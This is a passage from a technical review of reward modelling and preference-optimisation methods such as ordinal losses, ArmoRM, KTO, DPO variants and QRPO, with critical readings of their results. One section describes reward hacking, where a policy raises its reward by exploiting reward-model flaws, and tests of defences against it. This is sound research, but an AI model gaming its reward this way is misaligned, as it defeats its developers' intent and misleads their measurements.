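The symmetric likelihood loss did best overall, but its advantage varied by model and dataset. On RewardBench, it beat the best hand-set loss by 4.1 points with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, but by only 0.2 when Llama was trained on HelpSteer3. With Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, it trailed soft labels by 3.9 points. The other two ordinal losses averaged below simple scaling on both benchmarks, so modelling the grades as ordered categories is not enough by itself to beat simple scaling.

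Every result comes from a single random seed, and another experiment in the paper suggests how much chance may affect them. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved a share of the training grades up or down by one level. As that share rose from 25 to 100 per cent, RewardBench accuracy was 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and then 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent on the original grades. They conclude that the method is robust to errors in judging the strength of a preference. The result also suggests that exact strength mattered little for picking the winner, since the changes altered the strength of preferences but never reversed them. The accuracies vary by almost four points with no trend, which is more than most of the differences between losses in the main comparison.

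The main results omit the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show how much any of these methods gains over ignoring preference strength. A separate test with Llama and HelpSteer2 includes it. The plain model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, and the symmetric ordinal model 282. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues take to mean that the ordinal model's mistakes are less confident. But the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards in a narrow range, and the plain model has no similar constraint. A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap.

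### Predicting the grade itself

An ordinal model can also predict the strength of a preference. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade about 55 per cent of the time and came within one level about 85 per cent of the time. On a HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the figures were 29.7 and 72.5 per cent.

Many human grades lie near the middle of the scale, so a prediction can easily fall within one level of the human grade. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22 per cent of pairs have an average preference of zero, and in another 33 per cent one response is rated "slightly better". A model that always predicted "equal" would therefore be exactly right about 22 per cent of the time and within one level about 55 per cent. The ordinal model had learned something about preference strength, but less than one might infer from the 72.5 per cent figure.

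Afsharrad and colleagues also tried fitting thresholds to finished reward models that had learned from margins, scaling or soft labels. The resulting predictions came within one level of the correct label on only 37 to 49 per cent of test pairs, worse than always predicting "equal". The margin and scaled models had reached 78 and 69 per cent on the training pairs, but the thresholds were fitted to those same pairs, where the gaps in reward were probably wider than on new ones. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a stronger alternative to learning them during training.

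### One output per criterion

The same methods extend to several criteria by giving the reward model an output for each. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. The separate outputs were meant to show developers why a response scored well, for instance because it was helpful or merely because it was long.

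ArmoRM starts from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model already trained on comparisons. The team froze this network and used its last layer's output as features, $f(x,y)$. Each of ArmoRM's 19 outputs is a weighted sum of those features, with the weights fitted by linear regression to human or machine ratings from eight datasets. Only these weights had to be fitted, so a CPU was enough.

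Training a policy still requires a single number. The simplest solution is a fixed weighted average of the outputs, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered that too rigid, since safety matters for a question about explosives and hardly at all for algebra. They added a small network $g$ that reads only the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

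where $r_i'$ is output $i$ after a correction for length. In the paracetamol example, the curt answer scored 7 for accuracy and 2 for friendliness, and the friendly answer scored 1 and 7. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the curt answer 6.5 and the friendly one 1.6. If the prompt were a request for comfort and the weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the same scores would give 3.0 and 5.8, and the friendly answer would win.

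The team learned the weights from binary comparisons, training $g$ with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets while keeping everything else frozen. The comparisons therefore determine how much each output counts without changing what it measures, which the ratings had already determined.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features and 89.3 for an Nvidia reward model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were in difficult chat, from 65.1 to 76.8, and in reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. Its score in ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. But ArmoRM had also learned from additional ratings and comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having separate outputs.

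### Learning from comparisons and scores together

Reward models trained only on ratings for individual criteria often rank responses poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on both these ratings and comparisons between responses. One output learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, a second set of outputs learns the criterion scores by regression, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. The shared network continues to learn from both kinds of data, unlike the one in ArmoRM. The comparisons and ratings may come from different prompts and responses.

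Joint training improved both the comparison output and the criterion outputs. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, adding HelpSteer2's ratings raised the comparison output's RewardBench accuracy from 64.2 to 71.0 per cent. With ten times as many comparisons and UltraFeedback's ratings, the gain was smaller, from 68.2 to 72.8 per cent. The criterion outputs gained more. In a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, their average ranked 79.9 per cent of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 66.0 per cent when the model was trained on HelpSteer2's ratings alone.

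Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain the gains. The first gives a lower bound on the average of the criterion scores, $r_m$, in terms of the comparison score, $r_s$:

$$r_m(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and that the criterion scores tend to rise with overall preference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high comparison score ensures a respectable level of quality on the criteria. But bounded features make both scores bounded, so some $\varepsilon$ large enough to satisfy the inequality always exists. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small, and the theorem does not establish how small it is. The bound also concerns an average, so a response's excellent friendliness could make up for its recommending a lethal dose.

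The second theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives both sets of outputs a lower squared error than training either alone, because the shared network's parameters can be estimated more precisely from two datasets than from one. This assumes that one set of parameters is right for both tasks, which may not hold if the people who rate responses and the people who compare them value different things.

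### The reward-hacking tests

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model without improving its answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that using several criteria makes this harder, because a response would have to do well on all of them. They tested this with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that some response exploits a flaw, and they tested values up to 405. In the harder version of the test, the prompts came from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward model.

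A separate "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judges. A falling gold score indicates reward hacking if the trained reward model's score keeps rising. With the small Gemma model and unfamiliar prompts, the gold score fell with two existing defences against hacking. It fell in best-of-$n$ sampling with GRM, which also trains the reward model to keep producing text, and under PPO with ODIN, which separates length from quality. With the jointly trained model, the gold score rose steadily in both tests.

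When the team trained the criterion-score and comparison reward models separately and averaged their outputs, best-of-$n$ results were worse than with the comparison model alone. After joint training, the comparison output alone performed about as well as the average of both, so the ratings seem to help mainly by improving the shared features. With the larger Mistral model and unfamiliar prompts, even the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking, although the joint model still reached higher gold scores.

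The gold model was trained on comparisons from the same collection as the policy's prompts. It measures overall preference and may share biases with the models under test, such as giving higher scores to long answers. The experiments therefore support joint training for improving the overall reward, but they do not measure whether the policy improved on each criterion.

### Separate outputs or one general impression

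A reward model's "correctness" output may largely measure general quality. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness grades have a correlation of 0.94, which limits how distinct the two outputs can be. The raters' kappa for correctness is 0.79, which implies, by a standard formula for averaged ratings, that correctness grades from two separate panels of three would have a correlation of about 0.92. A panel's helpfulness grades therefore predict its own correctness grades about as well as a second panel's correctness grades would, so a reward model can learn little about the difference between the two.

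Length is another influence the outputs share. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that most of ArmoRM's outputs correlated highly with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the corrected output had zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. This removes the influence of length on average over that dataset, but the corrected outputs can still be correlated with each other for other reasons. The frozen features may add to this correlation, because the original network had learned only to predict which response people preferred overall. If it had merged accuracy and confident tone into one feature, no weighted sum of the features could separate them.

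Joint training could make the criterion outputs more alike. The comparison loss reshapes the shared features around overall preference, which helps these outputs rank responses but does nothing to keep them distinct. Zhang and colleagues also average the outputs with equal weights, so for HelpSteer2 a higher verbosity score raises the reward as much as a higher correctness score. RewardBench and RM-Bench cannot detect either problem because they record only whether the better response received the higher reward. A more direct test would change only the dose in an answer about paracetamol to a wrong one, then check that the correctness output falls and the friendliness output stays the same.

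The clearest evidence of separation comes from *Llama 2*, which describes how Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model on each. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model predicted the preferred response in 63.2 per cent of comparisons and the safety model in only 56.2 per cent, not far above chance. But on the safety test set, the helpfulness model did almost as well as the safety model, at 62.8 against 64.5 per cent. This may be because the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons. Many of the safety comparisons also had little to do with safety, since both responses were safe in 47 per cent of them. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18 per cent.

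## Training a model directly on scores

A developer can also skip the reward model and use scores directly in the policy's loss, as DPO does with comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a natural starting point because it learns from judgements of single responses, although those judgements are only binary labels.

### The KTO loss

KTO borrows from prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value gambles. According to the theory, people see an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply these ideas to the log-ratio $\ell = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. KTO minimises

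$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the value $v$ levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Sampling responses to measure it would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, averaging the log-ratios and replacing a negative average with zero.

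The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude changes to the policy. If training makes a good answer more likely by making all friendly text more likely, the policy drifts and $z_0$ also rises, so the good answer gains little value.

Each training step raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\beta u)\big(1-\sigma(\beta u)\big)$, where $u = \ell - z_0$. This factor is 0.25 when $u = 0$ and shrinks toward zero as $u$ moves away from 0 in either direction. For a desirable response with $u = -50$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.007. If KTO used $\log\sigma$ as its value function, as DPO does, the factor for that response would be 0.99. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have very little effect in KTO, whereas DPO's value function would give them the most weight.

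### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the family if, apart from weights and constants that do not depend on the policy, it assigns each response a value that is a non-decreasing function of the response's log-ratio relative to a reference point. DPO, which uses the losing response's implicit reward as the reference point, and PPO's clipped loss both qualify. The name is an analogy with hardware-aware programming and does not mean that the losses fully capture human behaviour.

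The team compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two other methods on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware losses matched or beat the others at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The simplified PPO learned from a fixed dataset with rewards of +1 and −1, and still did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Two methods of each kind are too few to show that being a human-aware loss caused the difference.

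KTO's default settings also depart from prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky estimated that the typical person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO weights the two equally. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5 per cent.

### KTO's results against DPO

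The best-known results come from a seven-billion-parameter model that the team trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. DPO used pairs of responses, while KTO used the same responses, each labeled separately. In one variant, KTO used only one response from each pair. In another, the team replaced KTO's value function with $\log\sigma$ and left the labels unchanged.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per pair | KTO with $\log\sigma$ |
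|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.6 |

The 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is large but imprecisely measured. All the GSM8K scores in this comparison are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 problems. If so, the lead has a standard error of about five points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

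Human judges preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers in the OpenAssistant dataset 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for DPO. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the team discarded 90 per cent of the desirable responses and gave the remaining ones more weight.

These results are the best evidence against the view that binary labels carry too little information to train on. A policy can learn as much from one bit per response as from one bit per pair, and sometimes more. But neither method used UltraFeedback's scores, so the experiment cannot show whether training on scores would have worked better. The last column of the table suggests that most of KTO's lead came from its loss function. With the same binary labels but DPO's value function, KTO's advantage on GSM8K shrank from 13.5 points to 2.5.

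Later evidence is less favourable to KTO. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) left KTO out of its experiments, partly because the SimPO paper had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO, on similar benchmarks.

### Ignoring noisy labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues partly attribute KTO's success to its fading force. If a labeller mistakenly marks the answer with eight grams of paracetamol as desirable, and the policy has already learned to avoid such answers, the wrong label barely changes it. The same mechanism can suppress a correct label that contradicts what the policy has learned. The team acknowledges this risk and suggests a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data. The mechanism also doesn't filter out wrong labels at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero.

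A second argument concerns people who disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of judges, more than half, prefers answer A to answer B. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by

$$\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

Even when most people prefer A to B, DPO can leave B the likelier answer if the reference model favours B strongly enough. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens only if the reference model makes B more than 58 times as likely as A. KTO keeps raising A relative to B, provided that desirable and undesirable responses have equal weight. It does so whether the majority is 51 or 90 per cent, and however much the minority cares.

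Both arguments are theoretical. The paper does not add wrong labels to a dataset and measure how each method performs. It recommends KTO when feedback is binary or noisy, and DPO when comparisons are clean and consistent.

### Weighting KTO by score

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a workaround for scores. With grades from 1 to 5, it might use a threshold of 3 and weight each response by how far its grade is from 3. The force at the start of training is then as follows.

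| Grade | Treated as | Weight | Starting force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undesirable | 2 | 0.50 down |
| 2 | undesirable | 1 | 0.25 down |
| 3 | neither | 0 | none |
| 4 | desirable | 1 | 0.25 up |
| 5 | desirable | 2 | 0.50 up |

A response graded 5 counts as much as two graded 4, and a response graded 3 has no effect on training, so the effort of judging it is wasted. Training raises the probability of responses graded 4 and 5 alike, and the loss on each keeps falling as its probability rises. The grade determines how strongly training changes a response's probability, but the loss has no target to set where that change should stop.

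Weighting also changes the balance between good and bad examples. The team found that KTO usually works best when the desirable responses have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. If 100 responses consist of 10 with grade 1, 10 with grade 2, 20 with grade 3, 40 with grade 4 and 20 with grade 5, the desirable responses have a total weight of 80 and the undesirable ones 30. $\lambda_U$ would then have to be about 1.8 to 2.7 times $\lambda_D$ to bring the ratio into the recommended range.

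No score-based extension of KTO has become established for language models. Follow-ups have mostly kept the binary label and changed what it applies to. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds labels for individual reasoning steps, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adds feedback on parts of a program, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to models that do not generate text one token at a time.

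### The normalising constant

The obvious target comes from the equation behind DPO. Under the ideal policy, a response's implicit reward equals its score minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant. A response should therefore become more likely if its score exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, and less likely otherwise. This threshold depends on the scores of the other possible answers to the prompt. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and, for each of two prompts, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 1/2 each.

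| Scores of the two answers | $\beta\log Z(x)$ | Best policy's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 4.62 | 27% and 73% |
| 1 and 4 | 3.36 | 5% and 95% |

The answer with a score of 4 should become less likely on the first prompt and more likely on the second. The weighted version of KTO would make it more likely on both. A score alone therefore does not determine even the direction of the update.

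With pairs the constant cancels, so on the first prompt the log-ratios of the two answers should differ by $5-4=1$, whatever its value.

Estimating the constant is usually infeasible. Matrenok and colleagues rewrite it as the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses. Rare responses with very high scores dominate that average. If scores follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

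KTO drops the constant, and its reference point does not replace it, because the reference point affects only the size of an update, not its direction. Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), described in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), replaces the constant with a value function learned alongside the policy. Matrenok and colleagues object that learning both at once sacrifices the simplicity and stability of methods like DPO. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) comes closest to a score-based KTO. It learns from scores of single outputs and approximates the threshold rule without computing $Z(x)$, but it was designed for models that generate images and other visual material.

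### Putting a graded gap into DPO

Several methods keep DPO's pairs but also use how much better the winner is. In the table, $h$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are their scores, and $p$ is the probability that the winner is really better.

| Method | Feedback | Loss | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | winner and loser | $-\log\sigma(h)$ | never |
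| DPO with an offset | also an offset $\Delta$ | $-\log\sigma(h-\Delta)$ | never |
| Conservative DPO | also $p$ | $-p\log\sigma(h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Geometric DPO | also $p$ | $-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)h\big)$ | never, if $p>0.5$ |
| REBEL | two scores | $\big(h-(s_w-s_l)\big)^2$ | $s_w-s_l$ |
| Reward-aware preference optimisation | two or more scores | distance between $h$ and $\eta(s_w-s_l)$ | $\eta(s_w-s_l)$ |

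The first four rows apply the previous section's reward-model losses, or close variants of them, to the policy's implicit rewards. $Z(x)$ cancels in every row.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, assume that a larger difference in scores should mean a larger gap in implicit reward. In most of their experiments, the offset is the logarithm of the score difference $g$. At the start of training, each pair's gradient therefore has a weight of $g/(1+g)$, compared with 0.5 for DPO. One experiment trained a model to write positive film reviews, with rewards between 0 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by less than 0.5, so their weight was below 0.33. Two with opposite sentiments differed by 1 to 2, which gave a weight of 0.50 to 0.67. The offset therefore worked more by reducing the weight of close pairs than by requiring wide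 gaps in implicit reward for clear ones.

Amini and colleagues trained many versions of each model and looked at the Pareto front, the set of versions that no other version beat on both reward and closeness to the original model. With 5,000 pairs of film reviews, every version on the front came from the offset method. With 10,000 pairs, 43 per cent of the versions on the front came from DPO. In a test on toxic prompts, the offset method cut toxicity by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO hardly reduced it.

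Only the summarisation experiment used human scores, on a seven-point scale. In direct comparisons at five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 preferred the offset method's summaries 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of the time. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five points, so this is weak evidence that human scores helped.

### Two ways to use a soft label

A soft label such as $p=0.7$ can come from the share of judges who prefer a response or from a model's estimate. Conservative DPO uses the label as a target, while the geometric version from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses it to weight the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. At the start of training, the two methods have equal gradients, proportional to $p-0.5$. Later, conservative DPO stops widening the gap when the policy's implied preference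 reaches $p$, while geometric DPO continues.

The paper argues that stopping there can leave the policy with poor answers. In its example, rewards rise steadily across 100 possible actions, and the training data is concentrated around the 20th and 70th. Conservative DPO reproduced the preferences accurately, but its most likely action still had a low reward. Plain and geometric DPO moved probability to actions with high rewards. A developer who always uses the most likely response would prefer the plain or geometric result.

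But the labels in this example came from a Bradley-Terry model, so conservative DPO had recovered the right reward gaps and its policy was optimal for the drift-penalised objective. Geometric DPO moves the policy further from the data by exaggerating those gaps. If conservative DPO's policy stays too close to mediocre data, a lower $\beta$ would also move it away.

In the language-model experiments, the paper reports that the geometric method consistently improved results on summarisation, dialogue and planning. The gains were largest when most labels indicated only modest confidence. Google's PaLM 2 generated the labels, so the experiments do not test soft labels from a panel of people.

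### Matching score differences

*REBEL* (2024), which uses the same form of loss as CDPO, treats the score difference as an exact target and fits it by least squares. It assumes that scores are cardinal, and it originally alternated between fitting and collecting new responses. Its developers report that it matched and sometimes beat more complex reinforcement-learning algorithms in generating both text and images.

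*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely these methods are related. Its framework matches the policy's gap to the score gap times a constant $\eta$, and the distance measure can vary. Squared distance gives essentially REBEL, while a KL distance gives conservative DPO with $p=\sigma\big(\eta(s_w-s_l)\big)$, so a difference of 3 points at $\eta=1$ becomes a soft label of 0.95. DPO is the limit as every target gap goes to infinity.

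The framework also handles more than two responses. Subtracting the other responses' average from each implicit reward and each score again cancels $Z(x)$. Models can learn from score gaps in responses the policy generates during training as well as in fixed datasets. When the policy generates the responses, the squared version with $\eta=1$ is equivalent to RLOO, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm.

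Sun and colleagues compared methods by using a reward model with 340 billion parameters both to label the training responses and to grade the trained policies. This shows which algorithm best optimizes for a known goal, but it assumes noise-free scores. In their first experiment, training on prompts similar to the test prompts led to higher rewards than training on synthetic prompts, but MT-Bench was too noisy to show a difference.

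### A target for one scored response

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that $Z(x)$ is known, which lets it set a target for a single response. Before training, the reference model generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The new reward, $R_q$, is the share of those responses that score no higher than the training response, so a response that matches or beats 90 per cent of them gets 0.9.

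For continuous scores, quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The normalising constant is then the same everywhere, $Z_q=\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, and training can minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(\beta\ell - t\big)^2\Big], \qquad t = R_q - \beta\log Z_q$$

Here $\ell$ is the same log-ratio as in the KTO loss, and $t$ is the value of $\beta\ell$ that the loss targets for each response. At $\beta=0.1$, the threshold $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.77.

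| Quantile | Target probability relative to the reference model |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 times |
| 0.77 | unchanged |
| 0.90 | 3.7 times |
| 1.00 | 10 times |

Only the top 23 per cent of the reference model's responses should become more likely. The share falls to 5 per cent at $\beta=0.01$ and 1 per cent at $\beta=0.001$. At such low settings, training mostly makes responses less likely and relies on the network to generalise towards better text. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results this way, but performance deteriorated sharply later in training. They recommend several rounds at a higher $\beta$, with a new reference model each time.

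A single-response target can also handle a pair where both answers are good. DPO has to lower the probability of one answer relative to the other, and in practice both probabilities often fall. QRPO can raise both if they are above the threshold.

### Results with scores from a reward model

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, varying the data and settings. In the chat experiments, the same reward model, ArmoRM, scored responses for QRPO and REBEL and picked the preferred responses for DPO and SimPO. The first four rows below give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. The last row gives the percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems, where the pass rate was the reward.

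| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or joint first in every row, though often by a small margin. REBEL's results fit the case for scores less well. It did worse than DPO in four rows and no better in the fifth, even though it used the exact difference in reward and DPO used only the sign. Whitfill and Slocum, who also trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, found that the same form of loss with scores from a reward model had a clear advantage over DPO. Tuning may explain part of the discrepancy, since Matrenok's team tried nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each method,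 and $\beta$ had a large effect in Whitfill and Slocum's experiments.

QRPO's success is weaker evidence for fine-grained scores than it first appears. On Magpie-Air, the team estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1. In effect, it showed only whether an answer did at least as well as one answer from the starting model. On UltraFeedback, the team used three reference responses, which allow four levels. More reference responses steadily improved results when the starting model had written the training answers, but made little difference when a stronger model had written them.

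In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO favoured longer answers, while REBEL and QRPO showed no such trend. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM's scores correct for length and that converting them to preferences loses the correction. That could explain REBEL's result, but QRPO's is harder to explain this way because QRPO had also reduced the scores to two values.

Human grades would raise another problem because a five-point scale produces many ties, which leave the quantiles unevenly spread. The team derived a version for such scales, in which the constant depends on how often the reference model receives each grade. However, their experiments used only reward-model scores and test pass rates.

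Even with perfect estimates, a quantile shows only where a response ranks among others to the same prompt. Suppose the reference model's answers about paracetamol range from safe to lethal, while its birthday poems are all almost equally good. The best medical answer and the best poem both get a quantile of 1 and, at $\beta=0.1$, a target of ten times their original probability. A developer can reshape the quantiles with another function, but using the same function for every prompt cannot restore the difference in importance between the medical answer and the poem.

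## Pass/fail rewards, partial credit, rubrics and confidence

When a program checks the answers, the reward is usually 1 or 0, which can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, then makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If every response in the group fails, or every one passes, every reward equals the average and the update contains only the drift penalty.

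If each response passes with probability $p$, a group of 16 gives no signal with probability $p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$.

| Chance that one response passes | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 44% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |

The policy therefore learns least from the problems it fails most often. KTO does not compare responses with each other, so it could still lower the probability of 16 failures, but the labels would not show what to write instead. *Step-KTO* samples eight solutions per problem and, if all eight are wrong, adds the known solution to the data as a correct example. If all eight are right, it leaves the problem out of that round.

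Partial credit can restore the training signal when every program fails. If four programs pass 0, 2, 5 and 9 of their ten tests, a pass/fail reward gives all four a zero. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the programs lie 1.18 and 0.59 standard deviations below the group's average and 0.29 and 1.47 above it, so training can favor the programs that pass more tests. This is useful only if passing more tests brings a program closer to a correct one, and a program that always returns the same value may pass several tests by luck.

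### Labels for reasoning steps

A pass/fail reward also treats the whole response as one unit. One wrong line makes an otherwise sound program less likely, and a lucky final answer makes the faulty reasoning behind it more likely. As *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out, such rewards carry no information about the quality of the reasoning. One remedy is to label the parts of a response separately and minimise

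$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$$

In *Step-KTO*, both terms are KTO losses and $\lambda$ is 1. The first term uses a binary label for the final answer, which a program checks. The second uses a binary label for each reasoning step, and its log-ratio covers only that step's tokens. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled the steps after reading the known solution. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after three rounds of training.

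| Measure | Starting model | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy (500 problems) | 53.4% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| AMC23 accuracy (40 problems) | 35.0% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| AIME24 accuracy (30 problems) | 3.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Correct MATH-500 solutions with a faulty step | 27.3% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Labels for the final answer alone produced most of the improvement on MATH-500. The step labels added 2.6 points, or 13 problems, with a standard error of about three points if the two sets of answers are independent. The 12.5-point gain on AMC23 is five problems. The step labels added 0.6 and 1.0 points on MATH-500 for two 70-billion-parameter models trained for a single round.

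The last row is more surprising because the step labels were meant to remove faulty steps. KTO cut their frequency by 6.2 points without step labels, and Step-KTO cut it by only 1.2 points more.

### Tests for single functions

Functions in a program can be checked automatically, unlike reasoning steps. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, a code model rewrote known solutions as several functions and wrote tests for each function. The policy then filled in the function bodies. To label each function the policy wrote, the team inserted it into the known solution, where all the other functions were correct, and ran its tests. Training combined these labels with a label for the whole program, using the same form of loss as Step-KTO.

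A repair experiment showed that the labels located real faults. The team replaced the functions labelled as wrong in failing programs with correct versions, and 74.9 per cent of the programs then passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9 per cent, and replacing functions labelled as correct repaired 1.2 per cent.

The effect on the trained policy was much smaller. On BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 11.5 per cent with KTO and 12.8 per cent with function labels added. The team reports a relative gain of 11.3 per cent, but the scores fit a benchmark of 148 problems, so the gain amounts to two more problems solved. It recurred in all three training runs with different random seeds, as did a gain of similar size on LiveCodeBench, another hard test. On five other benchmarks, the average difference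 was at most 0.2 points.

Most of the benefit seems to come from cases where the overall label and the function labels disagree. A program can pass the original tests even though one of its functions mishandles an input those tests don't cover. The Qwen model's data had about 1,400 such cases, and when the team ignored them, the gain on BigCodeBench Hard disappeared. Function labels could not replace the overall label, since the model solved only 10.0 per cent without it, fewer than with KTO.

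The accuracy of the labels mattered more than how finely they divided the program. When GPT-5.4 mini replaced the tests as the source of function labels, it agreed with the tests on 94.1 per cent of failing functions but only 52.2 per cent of passing ones. Training on its labels lowered the BigCodeBench Hard score by about a quarter, to below that of KTO with no function labels. Step-KTO's labels also came from a model, which may be one reason they added so little.

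### Scores for sentences

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *2D-DPO*, divided ordinary chat responses into sentences. GPT-4o scored each sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each quality so that one score would not influence another. A weighted sum of the five scores gives each sentence a coefficient $c$. The method then pairs the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst sentences of the rejected one, and each pair contributes

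$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, c_w\,\ell_w - \beta\, c_l\,\ell_l\big)$$

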